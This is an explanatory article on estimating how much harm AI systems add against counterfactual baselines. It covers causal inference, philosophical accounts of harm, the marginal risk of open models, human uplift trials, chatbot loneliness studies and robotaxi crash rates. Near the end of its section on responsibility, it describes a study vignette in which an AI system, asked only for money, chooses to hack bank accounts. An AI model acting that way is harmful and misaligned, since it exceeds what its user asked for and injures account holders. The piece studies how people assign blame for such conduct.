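# Measuring How Much Harm an AI System Adds: Comparisons with What People Would Have Done Anyway

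## What does it mean to say that an AI system caused a harm?

Measuring the harm an AI system causes means comparing what happened to the people who used it with what would have happened to the same people, over the same period, without it. Nobody can observe that second outcome, called the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it, mostly with methods developed in medicine and economics long before chatbots existed. Philosophers use much the same comparison to define harm itself, though the definition has strange implications in some cases.

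In an invented example, a million people use a chatbot for a year, and 40,000 of them have a depressive episode. If 38,000 of those people would have had an episode anyway, the chatbot added 2,000, which is 5% of the total but still many people. Anyone with good records can count the 40,000. The 38,000 is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the chatbot.

### Two outcomes for each person

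In his textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Peng Ding gives each person two potential outcomes. Here, $Y_i(1)$ is the outcome for person $i$ if she uses the chatbot, and $Y_i(0)$ is the outcome if she does not. Each outcome is 1 if she has an episode and 0 if she does not. The chatbot's effect on her is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, which equals 1 if the chatbot causes an episode she would not otherwise have had, −1 if it prevents one, and 0 if it makes no difference. Because she either uses the chatbot or does not, we can observe only one of the two outcomes.

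Comparing a user with her own past does not solve this problem. In Ding's example, a headache goes away after someone takes an aspirin, but it might have passed by itself. The person before the pill and the person after it count as two separate units, each with one outcome missing. The same applies to a user whose mood sinks in the months after she downloads a chatbot.

What researchers can hope to estimate is the average over many people, the average treatment effect:

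$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\{Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\}$$

In the example this is 0.040 − 0.038 = 0.002, or two extra episodes per thousand users.

The notation rests on two assumptions. The first is that there is no interference, meaning that one person's use of the AI doesn't affect other people's outcomes. Flu shots break this assumption because they also protect the friends of the people who get them. The second is that "using the chatbot" and "not using it" each mean one thing. A person without a chatbot might search the web, phone a friend or do nothing, and the size of the effect depends on which baseline the researcher picks.

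### Random assignment and confounding

If a coin flip determines who gets the chatbot, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The average outcome in the group without the chatbot then estimates what would have happened to the other group without it, so the difference between the two groups' averages estimates $\tau$.

Ding shows how much random assignment matters by simulating 500 patients for whom a treatment does harm on average, with a true effect close to −0.5. If a doctor knows which patients will benefit and treats only those, the treated patients end up 2.17 better off than the untreated ones. If the doctor instead decides whom to treat by flipping a coin, the difference is −0.55, which is close to the true effect.

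Outside experiments, people choose for themselves whether to use an AI system, so users and non-users may differ in ways that affect the outcome. Observers can mistake the effect of such a difference for an effect of the AI, a problem called confounding. The textbook case is a set of hospital records on kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded more often than a less invasive puncture on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). But its overall success rate was lower (78% against 83%) because it was used for 77% of patients with large stones and only 24% of those with small ones, and large stones are harder to treat by either method. Similarly, a chatbot that lonely people seek out could look harmful even while doing them some good.

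Researchers can adjust for stone size if it was recorded. In data on a job-training programme that Ding reanalyses, trainees earned about $8,500 less than other people before adjustment and about $1,070 more after adjustment for every variable in the file. But researchers can adjust only for variables they have, and records of chatbot use rarely include how lonely someone was the month before signing up.

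### When people ignore their assignment

People in experiments do not always do as researchers ask. Someone who has agreed to give up a chatbot may keep using it on a second phone. The safe course is still to compare people by the group they were randomly assigned to. Regrouping them by what they actually did brings back confounding because, as *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) warns, people who depart from their assignment may differ systematically from those who keep to it. Comparing the groups as assigned gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of the assignment itself, whether or not people complied.

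Suppose that assigning people to a chatbot raises their loneliness by 0.08 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the ordinary spread of loneliness between people. Suppose also that 80% of those assigned to the chatbot use it and that nobody in the other group does. The remaining 20% never touched it, so their assignment should have changed nothing for them, and the whole 0.08 must come from the compliers:

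$$\text{effect on compliers} = \frac{\text{intention-to-treat effect}}{\text{difference in the share using it}} = \frac{0.08}{0.80} = 0.10 \text{ SD}$$

The division is valid only if nobody does the opposite of what the researchers ask, and only if assignment affects people solely through their use of the chatbot. The second condition is the bigger worry, because a payment for quitting, or irritation at having to quit, can change someone's mood directly. Ding describes an experiment in which some doctors received letters urging them to vaccinate at-risk patients against flu. The letters changed whether a patient was vaccinated in only about 12% of cases, and the method estimated that those patients had a hospitalisation rate of roughly −0.5% when vaccinated, which is impossible. Ding takes this as evidence against the assumptions, although a figure that close to zero could also be noise.

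Dividing does not make a finding more certain, because the margin of error grows by the same factor. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (2025) calls the complier effect the more meaningful measure of how well a treatment works. That seems right for measuring what a chatbot does to the people who use it. The intention-to-treat effect is probably closer to what would happen if a health authority advised everyone to stop using the chatbot, because many people would ignore that advice too.

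### How much is 0.1 SD?

An effect of 0.1 standard deviations (SD) usually makes little difference to any one person. If the outcome follows a bell curve, an increase of 0.1 SD moves someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. A randomly chosen exposed person will score higher than a randomly chosen unexposed person about 53% of the time. On a ten-point scale of life satisfaction with an SD of 2, a drop of 0.1 SD is 0.2 points. That could mean that everybody lost 0.2 points, or that one person in ten lost two points and the rest lost nothing.

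A small shift in the average can put many more people at the extreme. If the whole distribution shifts by 0.1 SD, the share of people more than two SDs beyond the old average rises from about 2.3% to 2.9%, or about 6,000 more people per million. But a change in the average doesn't show whether the whole distribution shifted.

Scales also make experiments feasible with far fewer people. A simple experiment needs roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 SD. It would need nearly 150,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting the chatbot's effect on depressive episodes, a rise from 3.8% to 4.0%, by counting episodes.

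### Harm as being worse off than otherwise

So far "harm" has meant a bad outcome that the chatbot added. This is close to the most widely accepted philosophical definition, the comparative account, on which an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it. As Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for someone who is better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur.

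Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula. Let $a$ be the action taken, $y$ the outcome, $\bar{a}$ a default action for comparison, and $U$ a measure of how well off the person is. Leaving out background circumstances, the harm is

$$h(a,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}}=y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar{a},y^*) - U(a,y)\}$$

The sum covers every outcome $y^*$ the person might have had under the default action. Each outcome adds the amount by which she would have been better off, or zero if she would have been worse off, weighted by the outcome's probability given what did happen. The formula for benefit instead adds the amount by which she would have been worse off, or zero if she would have been better off. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected wellbeing between the action and the default.

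Two actions with the same average effect can do different amounts of harm. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments raise survival by 30 percentage points. Treatment 1 does this without killing anyone who would have lived, while treatment 2 saves 40% of all patients from dying of the disease but kills 10% who would have recovered without it.

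Researchers cannot tell these treatments apart from survival rates alone, however large the trial. In *What's the Harm?* (2022), Kallus makes the related point that a change with an average effect of zero can still leave a sizeable group worse off, and derives the tightest limits that the data allow on the size of that group. In the chatbot example, these limits are wide. Suppose an experiment establishes only the two totals, 40,000 episodes with the chatbot and 38,000 without. If the chatbot prevented no episodes, it harmed 2,000 people. But the totals would be the same if it caused all 40,000 episodes and prevented 38,000 among other users. The 2,000 is a net figure, and the number of people harmed could be anywhere from 2,000 to 40,000. Kallus's method narrows the range by using what researchers know about people before the treatment.

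### When someone else would have done the same damage

On the comparative account, an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. The account implies that Alice did not harm Bob, which hardly anyone believes. Philosophers call this the pre-emption problem. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives an example in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp that a rebel group was about to wipe out. A more everyday case would be a fraudster who uses a chatbot to talk a pensioner out of her savings, and who would otherwise have paid a human accomplice to do it equally well. A perfect experiment would find that the chatbot had no effect on her savings.

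Richens and colleagues respond by separating total harm from direct harm. They find the direct harm by removing Alice's theft while keeping Eve's behaviour as it actually was (she stole nothing). Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice directly harmed him, although the total harm is still zero. The causal structure does not determine which of the two matters, so the analyst has to decide. In one of their cases, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from taking $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal model, yet intuitively the thief harmed Bob and the shooter did not.

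Beckers and colleagues say that an event harms someone when it causes them to end up below a default level of wellbeing. Their test of causation can also hold other events fixed, so under their definition the drone harms the refugees. People will disagree about the right default, which Beckers and colleagues regard as a strength of the definition. Richens and colleagues object that the definition counts some harmless actions as harmful.

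The dispute continues. Thieme, in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, would keep the comparative account but revise it to prioritize the alternatives relevant in each situation. Adam Wingårdh, in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), thinks objections from special cases have limited force and offers a new objection.

In the fraud case, the chatbot's measured harm is correctly zero, because the pensioner would have lost just as much without it. The chatbot's maker may still bear some responsibility. Adding up the zeros for single systems can also understate the harm they do together. If ten chatbots all tell a man the same dangerous falsehood, and any one of them would have convinced him, each one's measured harm is zero because removing it alone would change nothing, even though removing all ten would make a large difference.

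### Effect, responsibility and blame

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a way to measure responsibility in such cases. An agent's degree of responsibility is $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent. In an election won 6–5, every winning vote is decisive, so each voter on the winning side has responsibility 1. In an 11–0 election, five other votes would have to switch first, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. By the same formula, each of the ten chatbots has responsibility 1/10.

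Blame depends on what the agent knew, or should have known. Halpern imagines ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may be fully responsible but hardly to blame, if nobody could have known of the side effect.

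*The Probability of Causation* (2017) distinguishes the effects of causes, which group studies estimate, from the causes of effects, which a court needs to know in an individual case. A finding that a chatbot added 2,000 episodes to the 38,000 that would have happened anyway does not identify which people had an episode because of the chatbot.

People's judgments of blame also differ from their judgments of what made the difference. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts and to rate the AI and its user from 0 to 100. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, 50 participants gave the AI 78 for blame and the user 45. In a second experiment, some participants read that the user had ordered the hacking. They gave the user 87 for blame and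 the AI 47, although their estimates of how likely the theft would have been without the user did not differ significantly from their estimates of how likely it would have been without the AI.

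## What should an AI system be compared with?

The effect of an AI system has no single value, because it depends on what people would have used or done instead. Take another invented example, a chatbot that advises people with chest pain. Of every 1,000 users who need to go to hospital, 60 stay at home after talking to it. Whether that makes the chatbot harmful depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Wrongly stay at home, per 1,000 | The chatbot (60 per 1,000) looks |
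|---|---|---|
| No help at all | 90 | helpful |
| A search engine | 60 | neutral |
| An average nurse on a phone line | 40 | harmful |
| The best available cardiologist | 10 | very harmful |
| Last year's version of the chatbot | 75 | helpful |

All five comparisons are correct, but they suit different decisions. A company deciding whether to replace last year's version with a new one should compare the two. A hospital thinking of replacing its phone line should compare the chatbot with the nurses it could hire. The comparison with a cardiologist is useful to patients who could see one, and perhaps to developers as a target. "No help" is the right baseline for people who would otherwise ask nobody.

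A regulator deciding whether to ban the chatbot needs a mixture of baselines, because its users would turn to different alternatives. Suppose that of every 1,000 users, 500 would search the web, 300 would do nothing and 200 would phone a nurse. If these groups are otherwise alike, a ban would lead 30 + 27 + 8 = 65 people to wrongly stay at home, slightly more than the 60 who do so with the chatbot. But the chatbot does worse than the nurse for the 200 who would have phoned one, because 12 of them wrongly stay at home instead of 8. This is called displacement, where AI use replaces something people would otherwise have done. Requiring the chatbot to pass those 200 people on to the nurse would cut the total to 56, which is better than either banning the chatbot or leaving it unchanged.

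"As good as a human" is vague unless it specifies which humans. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places several groups of people on one scale of ability at technical and scientific tests. Average people score 0.55, skilled generalists (such as PhD students from unrelated fields) 1.54, experts in the subject 2.54 and top performers 4.53. An AI system at 2.0 would score above the generalists and below the experts. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators must choose and describe their human baselines more carefully for comparisons to be meaningful. This applies both to contests between AI and human persuaders and to trials that compare a chatbot with a human texting partner.

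### Marginal risk

The usual baseline for deciding whether to release a model is the technology people already have. The harm a model adds beyond that baseline is its marginal risk. The term became prominent in the debate over open foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts that an earlier policy brief urged people to judge the risk of such models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies".

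Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that advice into a six-step procedure based on threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. The analyst first identifies the threat and the people likely to carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst next presents evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Skipping steps can lead to opposite conclusions from the same facts. For example, a model may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but that adds little risk if the same information is already on the internet.

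Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The studies could still be right, but on their own they did not show that open models made society less safe. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low in their own analysis of automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person with much less skill than Photoshop required, and could easily get around any guardrails.

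Judgments like these go out of date. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of its two risk thresholds, after rating its earlier models below that level. The procedure also leaves out the benefits of a release and risks nobody has thought of.

Developers now use existing models as a baseline. For instance, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares OpenAI's gpt-oss with open and closed models that people could already use. But according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still make no systematic comparison of this kind. It adds that a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm will follow, partly because users can later weaken a model's safety protections through further training.

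A baseline that moves with the market can also hide harm that builds up over several releases. Suppose five companies release models in turn, and each model raises the share of novices who can complete some dangerous task by 2 percentage points over the best model already available. Each release looks nearly harmless, but together they add 10 points. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) avoids this problem for biological and chemical risk by using a fixed baseline. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Against that baseline, the five increments add up. But OpenAI also says it may adjust its safety requirements if rivals release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards, as AINews reported in *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.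 That brings back the moving baseline, because OpenAI's own release would add less harm once a rival's less protected system was available.

### The Carnegie review

By the end of 2024, researchers had measured very few of generative AI's feared harms against any baseline. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, reviewed 86 articles and reports that discussed harms to the information environment. More than a third warned that AI would undermine democratic decision-making, but only nine claimed to measure an impact. All nine were one-off laboratory studies on limited topics. Some tested whether people could tell AI content from human content, or were confident that they could, and others tested whether AI content affected people's memory. Readers who cannot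 tell an AI-written falsehood from a human-written one do not necessarily believe more falsehoods than they did before.

Lai and colleagues also held a workshop with 16 investigators and researchers, which produced four questions that anyone serious about measurement has to answer. How will researchers detect that AI produced something? What is the baseline? Is the system under study fairly closed, like a hospital, or sprawling, like a democracy? What else affects the outcome?

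A baseline is easiest to find for online scams, because the authorities were recording losses before generative AI arrived. The earlier record of influence operations is mostly unsystematic case studies. Testing the fear that fabricated papers will erode trust in science requires two baselines, one for how often journals used to reject or retract unreliable papers and another for how much people used to trust research.

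These are mostly before-and-after comparisons, which have the same weakness as the aspirin example. Scam losses might have risen after 2022 without any AI, because of a new payment app or better reporting.

### Human uplift studies

An experiment can create its own baseline. In a human uplift study, researchers randomly give some people access to an AI system, set everyone the same task and compare how well the groups perform. In a typical biosecurity study, some novices can use only the internet, while others can also use several AI models. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, defines uplift relative to a "status quo" such as the internet. Uplift can be negative, which means that the group with AI access performed worse.

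The word "uplift" does not always imply the same baseline. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note that the UK's AI Safety Institute used it for help that AI gives to bad actors, while OpenAI used it for the improvement of one model over another. In their 33 guidelines, they ask researchers to specify and justify what the control group gets, whether that is no tool, a dummy interface, a different tool or standard practice.

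Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running one. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. By the same calculation used for the sample sizes given earlier, an evenly split study of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.5 SD or more. A study that finds "no significant uplift" may therefore have missed an effect that matters a great deal for a dangerous task.

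Several interviewees had trouble deciding what "without AI" should mean. Programmers had automatic code completion long before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so researchers studying Copilot have to specify whether the control group keeps the older tool.

The AI system can also change during the experiment. One researcher noticed that nominally the same model had begun to refuse many more requests. If an update reaches everyone in the AI group at once, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If only some participants get the update, people in the AI group are no longer all receiving the same treatment, which violates one of the two assumptions behind the average treatment effect.

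People in control groups use AI anyway, which is probably the most damaging problem for the baseline. One interviewee remarked that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug themselves, whereas anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Paying participants for good results makes a study more realistic but gives the control group a reason to cheat. Participants given the AI may also pass on what they learned from it to control participants in the same class or laboratory, which is a form of interference.

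Suppose AI raises people's success rate on a task by 10 percentage points, and everybody in the AI group uses it. If 30% of the control group secretly uses it too, the measured difference falls to 7 points. If 90% do, it falls to 1 point, although the AI's effect on its users hasn't changed. The correction for non-compliance described earlier recovers the 10 points, though in the 90% case the margin of error is ten times as large. It works only if the researchers know how many people in the control group used the AI, so Kelly and colleagues want them to log AI use in both groups.

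A well-run study may still not answer the question a company or government has asked. Kelly and colleagues observe that many capability thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities or automating expert-level work without saying whether the human baseline is AI-assisted. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement, for example, refers to its researchers' "2024 baseline", and AI coding tools were already in wide use that year. A model might help an unaided researcher a lot but add little for one who already works with last year's model.

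### The disappearing no-AI baseline

Researchers can still stop a control group from using AI for a supervised afternoon, but doing so for weeks of ordinary work is getting harder, as METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found with software developers. In its first study, from February to June 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and tasks took 19% longer with AI. In August 2025 it began a second study with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group.

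This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable. More developers now refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

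The same could happen in a study of harm. If the people who depend most on a chatbot refuse to join because they might lose access to it, the study will measure the chatbot's effect only on people who depend on it less.

METR is considering several other designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay might persuade more developers to comply, and assigning fixed tasks would prevent developers from holding back tasks they want to use AI for. METR could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but even more might refuse. Questionnaires and records of ordinary AI use don't need a no-AI group, but people judge their own productivity badly, and those who use AI a lot differ from those who don't.

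Researchers can also give one group a new model and another group an old one, and few people will refuse to take part. Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners want developers to keep fixed versions of their models available for this. They also suggest staged launches, in which some people get access before others for reasons unrelated to who they are. Both approaches measure the effect of the latest advance, but not how much all the earlier advances have added. One interviewee worried about a "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline rises gradually and nobody notices how much capabilities have grown.

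Measuring the total harm AI adds requires a baseline from before AI spread, such as OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools. Researchers can try to recreate one by blocking chatbots and giving participants old software, but the participants will have learned some of what they know from AI, and many of the web pages they consult will be AI-written. The alternative is to use measurements made before AI spread, if they exist.

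## What can incident counts and user surveys show?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The two groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% came to over a million people a week (*OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, TechBriefly, 2025).

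These figures don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. OpenAI counts a user who discusses suicide the same way whether or not she was planning it before she opened the app, and whether the conversation made her safer or pushed her closer to acting.

### Base rates

Estimating ChatGPT's effect also requires the base rate, meaning how common suicidal planning is among comparable people who don't use it. Assuming the two groups are otherwise alike, a base rate of 0.10% a week would mean ChatGPT accounts for an extra 0.05 percentage points, or 400,000 people a week. If the base rate is 0.15%, ChatGPT causes no net increase. If it is 0.20%, ChatGPT may be protecting people.

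National health surveys often measure rates over the past year, which are much higher than weekly rates, so a researcher can't simply use them as the base rate. If 1% of a population goes through one four-week spell of suicidal planning a year, only about 0.08% of the population is in such a spell in any given week. Comparing ChatGPT's weekly 0.15% with the yearly 1% would make the chatbot look protective, even though its users' rate is almost double the population's weekly rate. Non-users also have no ChatGPT conversations to scan, so a fair comparison needs a measure that works for both groups, such as a questionnaire or hospital records.

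The 0.15% figure is uncertain. OpenAI compares its detection system to a test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones even if it is highly accurate. For example, if 0.10% of users are really planning suicide, and the system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, it will report 0.15%, and almost half of the people it flags will be false alarms. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. A rise in the count could come from better detection, or from users becoming more willing to confide in a chatbot.

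OpenAI's one comparison with a baseline was between two models. Clinicians judged that the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. This is evidence about what the chatbot writes, but OpenAI did not measure whether fewer users came to harm as a result.

### Which came first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

Surveys can put the same questions to users and non-users, so both groups are measured in the same way. But a survey taken at a single time can't distinguish an effect of the chatbot from reverse causation, such as loneliness leading people to use it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely and the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. If half of the lonely people and a quarter of the others use it, 33% of users will be lonely, compared with 14% of non-users.

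Surveying the same people repeatedly helps researchers see which change came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that at each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots socially, for example for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

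Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways and got different results. The first was a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. People whose social use of chatbots increased tended to feel more isolated four months later, and feeling isolated also predicted later chatbot use. The second was a broader and more stable scale of social connection. On that scale, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

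In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains this difference by saying that the effects are subtle, so they are more likely to appear in people's feelings of isolation than in their stable self-image. That is plausible, but significance on one measure but not the other doesn't establish that the two effects differ in size. Folk and Dunn also call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

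Knowing the order of events doesn't remove confounding either. Someone sliding into depression might first turn to a chatbot and then, months later, feel more isolated, even if the chatbot had no effect. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events such as moving house or a breakup. According to Hedrih, breakups tended to precede a loss of social connection but not an increase in chatbot use, which makes them an unlikely explanation. A gradual decline in someone's mood is much harder to rule out. Attrition is another concern, because only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

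### A year with AI companions

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. It surveyed 439 of those users again about a year later. Both surveys measured how far the chatbots had become part of users' daily lives, whether users used them for companionship, and how much users confided in them.

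When the analysis controlled for initial wellbeing and later use, heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. The estimates were about −0.03 SD for each SD of use, too small to distinguish from zero. But people who used the chatbots heavily at the start tended to still use them heavily a year later, and this later use was associated with lower wellbeing. The indirect link was statistically significant but similarly small, at 0.02 to 0.03 SD.

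Zhang and colleagues think displacement explains much of the link between later use and lower wellbeing. In the second survey, an extra SD of chatbot use was associated with 0.17 SD less time with other people in person, and an extra SD of time with people was associated with about 0.14 SD higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives an indirect association of roughly 0.02 SD lower wellbeing per extra SD of chatbot use.

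The study measured later chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. The same pattern would appear if people lost touch with friends during the year and talked to a chatbot more as a result. The first survey didn't ask about time spent with people, so the data can't show whether that time fell as chatbot use rose. Everyone in the study already used chatbots at the start, and about half had done so for more than a year, so any harm or benefit from their first months of use had already happened.

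Attrition was severe too, at 63%, mostly because about 60% of the original participants had left the recruitment site. But happier people and heavier users were also less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for this, but they acknowledge that it can't eliminate bias from differences they did not observe.

Together, the two studies are decent evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots, but much weaker evidence that chatbots make people lonelier.

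### Checking survey methods against an experiment

One way to measure the error in adjusted comparisons of users and non-users is to run a randomised experiment and an observational study on the same people and compare the results. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022) did this four times on Twitter, with millions of users each time, in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*.

The four features were personalised push notifications, personalised emails, an algorithmically ranked timeline and a filter that hid low-quality notifications. Twitter had randomly assigned some users never to get a feature. The others got it by default but could switch it off, and between 1% and 10% did. Milli and colleagues got the experimental answer by comparing the two assigned groups and correcting for those who opted out. For the observational answer, they ignored the group that never got the feature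 and compared people who kept it with people who switched it off, as an outside researcher without an experiment would have to do.

They tried a simple comparison of averages and three standard methods of adjustment, two of which used 12 facts about each account, including its age and its number of tweets and followers. For the notifications, emails and timeline, every method got the direction of the effect wrong. In the experiments, personalisation made people spend more time on Twitter, but the observational estimates implied that it made them spend less. For the filter, the methods got the direction right but overstated how much it reduced blocking of strangers by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

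The usual diagnostic did not detect the problem, because after weighting, users who kept a feature and users who switched it off looked alike on almost all of the 12 facts. They probably still differed in what they wanted from Twitter. Some may have been enthusiasts who both changed their settings and spent hours on the site. Others may have switched a feature off because they liked Twitter better without it, and then stayed longer. Milli and colleagues call this a catch-22: platforms give users choices partly because nobody can model their preferences well, but a reliable observational study needs such a model.

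The same problem arises with chatbots, but the Twitter result doesn't mean that every observational study is unreliable. The people who opted out were a small and unusual minority, and the methods did not use measurements of each person's behaviour just before the choice. Folk and Dunn at least had earlier measurements of loneliness. Milli and colleagues note that observational studies have matched experiments closely on some medical treatments, but less closely on job training and online advertising.

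### Did the chatbot cause this particular case?

Suppose researchers overcome all these problems and find that 6 in every 10,000 users of a chatbot have a psychotic episode within a year, versus 4 in every 10,000 comparable non-users. The relative risk, the first rate divided by the second, is 1.5. The family of one user who had an episode asks whether he would have stayed well without the chatbot. The chance that he would have is called the probability of necessity.

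Of the six cases among 10,000 users, four would have happened anyway, so the chatbot was necessary for two. With $p_1$ as the rate among users, $p_0$ as the rate among non-users and $RR$ as the relative risk,

$$\text{probability of necessity} = \frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1} = 1-\frac{1}{RR} = 1-\frac{1}{1.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

This calculation assumes no confounding and that the chatbot never prevents an episode. If it did prevent some, it must have caused more than two of the six, so one third is only a lower limit without the second assumption.

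Civil courts often ask whether something was more likely than not the cause. Under both assumptions, the probability exceeds one half when the relative risk exceeds 2. A chatbot with a relative risk of 1.5 could cause thousands of episodes across a large population, and no single family could meet that standard from the statistics alone.

The one-third figure applies to a user about whom nothing else is known. If he belongs to a group whose risk quadruples with use, the figure for him is three quarters. His chat history might raise the figure or lower it, for instance by showing that his delusions began before he downloaded the app. A study of yearly rates can also miss the chatbot's effect on timing. If the chatbot brought on an episode in March that would otherwise have come in October, the study counts it as one that would have happened anyway.

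### Why rare harms need incident reports

The best argument for collecting incidents is that experiments are far too small to find rare harms. If a harm affects 1 person in 1,000 without a chatbot and 2 in 1,000 with one, a trial needs about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the psychosis example, a rise from 4 to 6 in 10,000, it needs about 196,000 in each group.

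Existing trials are much smaller than that. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had 183 participants, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had 981. Neither found significant overall effects of the conditions it assigned. If a crisis normally strikes 1 person in 1,000 over the length of a study, we would expect about one case in total in the larger trial. Even if none of 1,000 chatbot users in a trial had a crisis, that would not rule out a true rate of 3 in 1,000. Researchers also can't ethically assign a chatbot to someone in acute danger to see what happens.

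Incident reports can draw on hundreds of millions of users, and even a few reports can be convincing if the base rate is close to zero. If an unusual kind of poisoning affects 1 in 10 million non-users and 1 in 100,000 users, the relative risk is 100, and the formula gives a probability of necessity of 99%. A chat log in which the bot recommends the poison would strengthen the case. But suicidal planning and psychosis were common long before chatbots. Individual reports of them can suggest how a chatbot might do harm and which users researchers should study, but not how often chatbots do harm.

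### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a much easier case. A crash is the same kind of event whoever is driving, miles driven measure exposure, and police forces have recorded human crashes for decades. Adjusting for miles matters because a growing fleet can have more crashes even as it gets safer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that driverless-car incidents rose very slightly over time while incidents per million miles fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. The rate is also rough, because the incidents came from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California.

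The newest comparison comes from Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, and covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. These are its figures per million miles:

| Crashes | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

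The difference in the first row is 55 crashes, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

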